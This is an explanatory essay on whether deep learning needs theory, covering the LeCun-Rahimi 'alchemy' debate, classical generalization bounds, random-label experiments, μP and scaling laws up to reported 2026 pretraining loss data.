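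Huszár accepted methods without a theory, but not careless evaluation, such as running countless experiments and reporting only the best result. He also said researchers shouldn't ignore theory once it is available. He had found theoretical problems in scheduled sampling, a way of training networks that produce sequences, and in elastic weight consolidation, which is meant to stop a network from forgetting old tasks. Reviewers replied that both worked in practice. His examples matter because they show people resisting theory after it arrives, while LeCun's history covers only the period before.

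In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak defends searching where the light is. He grants that LeCun is right about practical goals, and quotes Jack Edmonds, a founder of the theory of efficient algorithms, who warned against letting a rigid criterion hold back useful algorithms. But he argues that someone who wants to understand the terrain can sensibly start under the streetlight and then extend the light. A reader of Barak's post applied the metaphor to practitioners, saying that they optimize the scores they can see while tiny changes to an image make their networks fail.

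Barak also mentions that in his teaching he compares cryptography before Claude Shannon and public-key methods to alchemy. The comparison shows a limit of LeCun's examples. A steam engine that pumps water clearly works, but a cipher can appear to work for years while an enemy reads the messages.

### LeCun's later views

By 2019 LeCun had moved some way towards Rahimi. In his abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study, he called empiricism "a perfectly legitimate method of investigation, albeit an inefficient one". He said that a theory, even a purely conceptual one, would greatly speed up progress, and that the task was to develop the equivalent of thermodynamics for learning. He still cautioned that general theories have limited practical consequences.

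LeCun still disliked the word alchemy. When the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert used it in 2023, LeCun mocked people "who think theory has some magical properties", according to VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*. Gilbert objected that the engineers in LeCun's examples understood the mechanisms because their work rested on natural science. That fits radio but is wrong about the early steam engine. Gilbert argued more convincingly that theory tells an engineer how to dam either a stream or a river, whereas large language models had grown too large for anyone to know how to investigate them.

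LeCun's more recent remarks support both sides of the dispute. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss using neural networks to predict systems such as materials or turbulent fluids without explaining them. LeCun says some collective behaviour can't usefully be reduced to a few equations, which is close to his doubt about simple theorems. But he also says AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", not just larger versions of current systems. And he argues that the whole process of science exists to stop researchers from fooling themselves, which is almost what Rahimi and Recht meant by the rigor police.

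### Testing as a substitute for understanding

AI capabilities have grown enormously since 2017, mostly without a theory of why the methods work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. This is strong evidence for LeCun's claim that invention can get far ahead of theory.

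Models improve fastest in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress has been less impressive where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation based on three kinds of rigor: conceptual (clear terms), epistemic (reliable scientific knowledge) and operational (systems that perform dependably in use). Operational rigor builds on theory in aeronautics, but in AI, he writes, it "substitutes for" theory. Developers can measure a system's performance, train it to score better, and repeat the process without knowing why it works. Doctors can't experiment on patients so freely, and engineers can't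 build thousands of bridges to see which ones stand. Nguyen attributes this substitution to deep learning rather than to AI in general, since earlier approaches were easier to analyse but more limited.

Rahimi's worry was about high-stakes uses such as health care, and testing meets part of it. A hospital can test a diagnostic system on its own patients and keep monitoring it. But tests become expensive when failures must be rare. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

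(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails once in 10,000 tests on average, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5% only after about 30,000 tests. So a developer needs roughly that many tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower.

The test cases also have to resemble the cases that come up in use. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognize cows much more reliably on grass than on a beach. A test set of cows in fields wouldn't reveal the problem, however many photographs it contained. A tester would have to suspect that the classifier relies on the background before thinking to test it on a beach, and that suspicion already involves some understanding of how the classifier works.

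Nguyen himself thinks the substitution breaks down for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers of powerful systems have to know what those systems will not do, even in situations that no test covered, so they need to know whether an intended goal persists outside training. Kaplan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed tying development to this kind of knowledge. Laboratories would adopt limits on capability and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

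## What research has since explained about deep learning

LeCun expected theory to follow once neural networks had become useful. Above all, a theory of neural networks has to explain why they generalize, because they often have far more parameters than training examples and could simply memorize the examples. A year before the talk, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that the standard theory could not explain this. Its five authors included Recht and Moritz Hardt, the colleague who had told Rahimi to fix whatever he disliked.

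### The classical guarantee

Suppose someone picks a classifier before seeing any data. Its error on n random examples will probably be close to its true error, just as a poll of n random people will usually be close to the opinion of the whole country. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the two errors differ by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²).

Training breaks this reasoning, because it picks the classifier after seeing the examples and favours one that happens to fit them. Uniform convergence gets around the problem by covering every classifier h in the class at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

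|true error of h − training error of h| ≤ ε for every h in the class

The guarantee then holds for whichever classifier training picks. If the class contains N classifiers, their chances of failure add up to at most 2N exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, ε is 0.6 percentage points for a single classifier and only 1.3 points for a million of them. But a network with 1,649,402 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can represent up to 2 to the power of 52.8 million classifiers. For that class, ε is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because no gap can exceed 100 points.

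Counting classifiers is crude, since many of them behave alike. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well a class can fit pure noise:

R = E [ max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here h answers +1 or −1, each σᵢ is a coin flip that also comes out as +1 or −1, and E is the average over the flips. The product σᵢh(xᵢ) is 1 where the classifier matches the coin and −1 where it doesn't. A single classifier matches about half the flips, so R is 0. If the class contains a match for every possible sequence of flips, R is 1. A standard theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

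true error ≤ training error + R + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

A small R makes this a useful promise, and R = 1 makes it worthless.

### Random labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". They kept everything else the same, including the learning rate. Nothing in the images predicts these labels, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. The results below are for networks trained without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

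| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch norm | 1,649,402 | 100% | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

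Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images with scrambled pixels and images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes without any retuning.

Even a much smaller network could do this in principle. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network of the form

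f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0)

can fit any labels on n examples. Choose a so that every example has a different value of a·x, sort the examples by that value, and place one threshold bⱼ just below each. The first example then activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. One can set w₁ to fit the first example, then w₂ to fit the second without disturbing the first, and continue to the end. With d numbers per input, this takes 2n + d parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072, a sixteenth of what Inception has.

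The random-label result defeats the classical explanation because it shows that a bound from Rademacher complexity can't distinguish a network that generalizes from one that memorizes. The bound depends on the network and the images but not on the labels. Both Inception runs used the same network and images, so the same bound applies to both. The generalization gap was 90 points with random labels, so a valid bound can't be much lower than that, even though the gap with the true labels was only 14 points.

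Uniform stability, another classical tool, has the same defect. It measures how much changing one training example can alter the result, whatever the labels are. Hardt and Recht had used it with Yoram Singer to explain why networks generalize after a short training run, so the criticism also applied to their own earlier work.

Techniques against memorizing don't explain the difference either. Data augmentation and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, the network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with such techniques turned on. (AlexNet was an exception, and failed to fit random labels with weight decay.)

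The paper reports a simple experiment of the kind Rahimi asked for a year later. It eliminated one explanation but did not offer another. It does not show that networks memorize when the labels are real, and it does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on a network's learned weights. The five authors added the word "still" to the title when they published an updated version in 2021.

### Bounds that grow with more data

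Perhaps a network trained on true labels ends up with smaller weights, or stays closer to its starting point, and so belongs to a much smaller class. Over the next few years, researchers proved many bounds based on this idea. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested whether these bounds track the error they are meant to explain. They trained five-layer networks to recognize handwritten digits, using training sets that ranged from 128 to 32,768 examples.

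As the number of training examples, m, increased, the networks' test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, but two leading generalization bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 256 times as much data, the networks made about one-eleventh as many errors, while the bounds rose more than fortyfold. The bounds grew because they divide a measure of the weights by √m, and that measure grew faster than √m. They behaved better when the networks were trained on larger batches.

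Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in some cases no bound from uniform convergence can work. A simplified version of their first example needs only a linear classifier. Each input x has two parts: a weak signal ys, where the label y is +1 or −1, and a vector z of random noise with length about 1 and far more than m entries. Training adds up the examples, each multiplied by its label:

w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ = (ms, Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ)

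Let s² = 1/(2m). On a new example, the signal adds ms² = ½ to the score of the right label. The noise adds almost nothing, because the new z is unrelated to the stored ones, so the classifier is almost always right. If the noise in every training example is reversed, from z to −z, the signal still adds ½, but the stored noise subtracts about 1, and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

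The reversed dataset was just as likely to be drawn as the original. So for a typical dataset, the classifier trained on its reversed version is almost always right on new data but wrong on every example in the original. A uniform convergence bound has to cover that classifier too, since training could have produced it. The best such bound is therefore close to 100%, even when it covers only the classifiers that training can produce.

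These are constructed cases, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as weight decay. But the linear example explains how a model can memorize details of its training data and still generalize. The memorized noise has almost no effect on the model's predictions for new examples.

### A preference for simple solutions

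Many researchers now look to the training method to explain why deep networks generalize. They suggest that gradient descent favours simple parameter settings among all those that fit the training data perfectly, and that these settings generalize.

The first half of this can be proved for linear models. For example, the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits a single training example with input (2, 1) and answer 5 whenever 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. Every gradient step moves the weights along the direction (2, 1), so training that starts from zero ends at w = (2, 1), the shortest weight vector that fits the example, also called the solution with the smallest norm.

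Whether the trained model generalizes depends on the true rule. If the true rule is 2x₁ + x₂, training has found it. But 5x₂ also fits the example, and if that is the true rule, the model predicts 1 instead of 5 for the input (0, 1).

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make this objection in general terms. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of models, and a theorem links a simple class to a small generalization gap. The newer accounts call an individual model simple if it has a low norm or a short description, but no theorem links those properties to generalization. They argue that these accounts rely on the name "simplicity" where the classical theory relied on a theorem.

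The explanation could still be right despite this objection, because a preference for small weights may suit photographs and text very well. But that is a claim about the data, which somebody has to state and test, and there is already some evidence against its simplest version. Zhang and colleagues found that processing images of digits differently before training gave a solution with a larger norm and a lower test error. The random-label experiment also suggests that the data matter, since changing only the labels destroyed generalization.

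### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they want a theory that predicts what happens on average during training, as mechanics predicts the motion of objects, and no longer ask for guarantees of this kind. They call this theory "learning mechanics". Recht made a similar recommendation in 2018, saying that AI should learn from physicists.

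They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, and can learn more from limiting cases such as infinitely wide networks. Simple empirical laws describe quantities such as test error. Theories can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training. Very different networks often show the same behaviour.

Linear networks like the one in Rahimi's talk are among the solvable cases. Consider a single direction that the target matrix stretches by a, with one weight per layer and error ½(a − w₁w₂)². If both weights start at the same small value and the steps are small, their product p grows at the rate

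2p(a − p)

So *p* stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at *a*. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/*a*. If one direction is 10⁵ times weaker than another, the network needs about 10⁵ times as long to learn it, which produces a stall like the one Rahimi demonstrated.

The clearest practical success concerns the learning rate. Finding a good rate by trial and error on a large model is very expensive, and a rate that suits a small model often fails on a wider one. Each unit in a network adds up N weighted inputs. Its weights are random at the start, so the contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only as √N. The usual starting weights are scaled to offset this growth. But a training step pushes all the contributions in the same direction, so their changes don't cancel. The Adam optimizer changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, however large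 the gradient is, so one step changes the sum by about ηN. The same learning rate therefore changes the sum about sixteen times as much at a width of 4,096 as at 256.

A method called μP (maximal update parametrization) divides the learning rate of such layers by N and scales the other layers by similar reasoning. Each layer's outputs then change by about the same amount per step at any width, and the best settings for a small model stay close to the best for a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues, who developed the method, reported large tests of it in 2022. They tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings to train one the size of BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The larger model beat BERT-large's published results. A model the size of GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter version, trained with settings from a 40-million-parameter model, also beat the published results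 for that version, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as the training.

μP partly addresses Chollet's complaint that people choose learning rates without understanding them. Networks can be trained without it, but it replaces some of the trial and error with a calculation.

One success in ten years may not seem like much, and Simon and colleagues concede that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". LawrenceC, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, reviewed their paper in 2026 and found its applications weak. LawrenceC argued that the theory had mostly explained known phenomena, and that engineers could have found rules like μP by experiment or from a toy model.

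Days later LawrenceC partly retracted this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. μP had grown out of years of research on infinitely wide networks, though LawrenceC had remembered it as the achievement of one genius, Yang. In one such limit, a network behaves like a kernel machine with a fixed kernel, much like the machines Rahimi and Recht imitated in 2007. Its hidden layers barely change during training, and real networks often outperform it. Another limit lets the hidden layers learn. Yang's framework includes both limits and also drew on Google Brain's work on how signals travel through wide random networks.

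This history is a good answer to the claim that μP didn't need the theory, because a toy model that reproduces the rule afterwards doesn't show that anyone would have found the rule without the theory. However, LawrenceC still calls μP the main, or perhaps only, concrete application of the theory, and thinks nobody has explained why large networks generalize or which features they will learn.

### Scaling laws and the loss data of 2026

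Scaling laws are another candidate for useful knowledge. They predict a model's error from its size, its data or its computing power, without explaining why the error falls as it does. In its simplest form, such a law says that

L = k C^−α

where L is the model's loss on new text, C the computing power spent on training, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. For language models, Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that α is about 0.05. Ten times as much computing power then cuts the loss by 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts 11% from a smaller number. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the loss should fall by a little less each year.

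Such a law lets a laboratory estimate how well a large model will perform before paying to train it. Kaplan, now at Anthropic, still calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text.

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The losses are measured as log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

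*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast, although the simple law had suggested a slowdown. In other words, the typical probability of the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of 17% a year after it.

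More computing power alone can hardly explain this. Under the formula, for the fall to become seven times faster, the logarithm of C must grow at least seven times as fast. If computing power had been growing fourfold a year, its growth would have had to rise to about 16,000-fold a year.

But a scaling law holds only for a fixed training recipe, meaning the same model design, training method and kind of data. A better recipe changes the law's constants. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effect of better recipes by training small models with every combination of model designs and public datasets from different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the computing power needed to reach a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. A scaling law fitted to the models of 2019 could not have predicted those gains.

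The acceleration may also exaggerate how much the pace of research changed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep drop, even if research advanced steadily. This fits what Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

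Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurements. The code sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the scores. That change came well before 2026, so it can't by itself explain the recent drop. A larger share of code in the training data might explain part of the drop, since the test sample is code.

OpenAI's data don't refute scaling laws, because the graph plots loss against dates. A test of the laws would require plotting loss against computing power, which Raschka would like to see. But the data do show that the laws are of little use for predicting the pace of the field when the recipes keep changing.

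The laws also predict loss rather than what a model can do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responding to OpenAI's graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". GPT-4o and o3, two earlier OpenAI models, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers.
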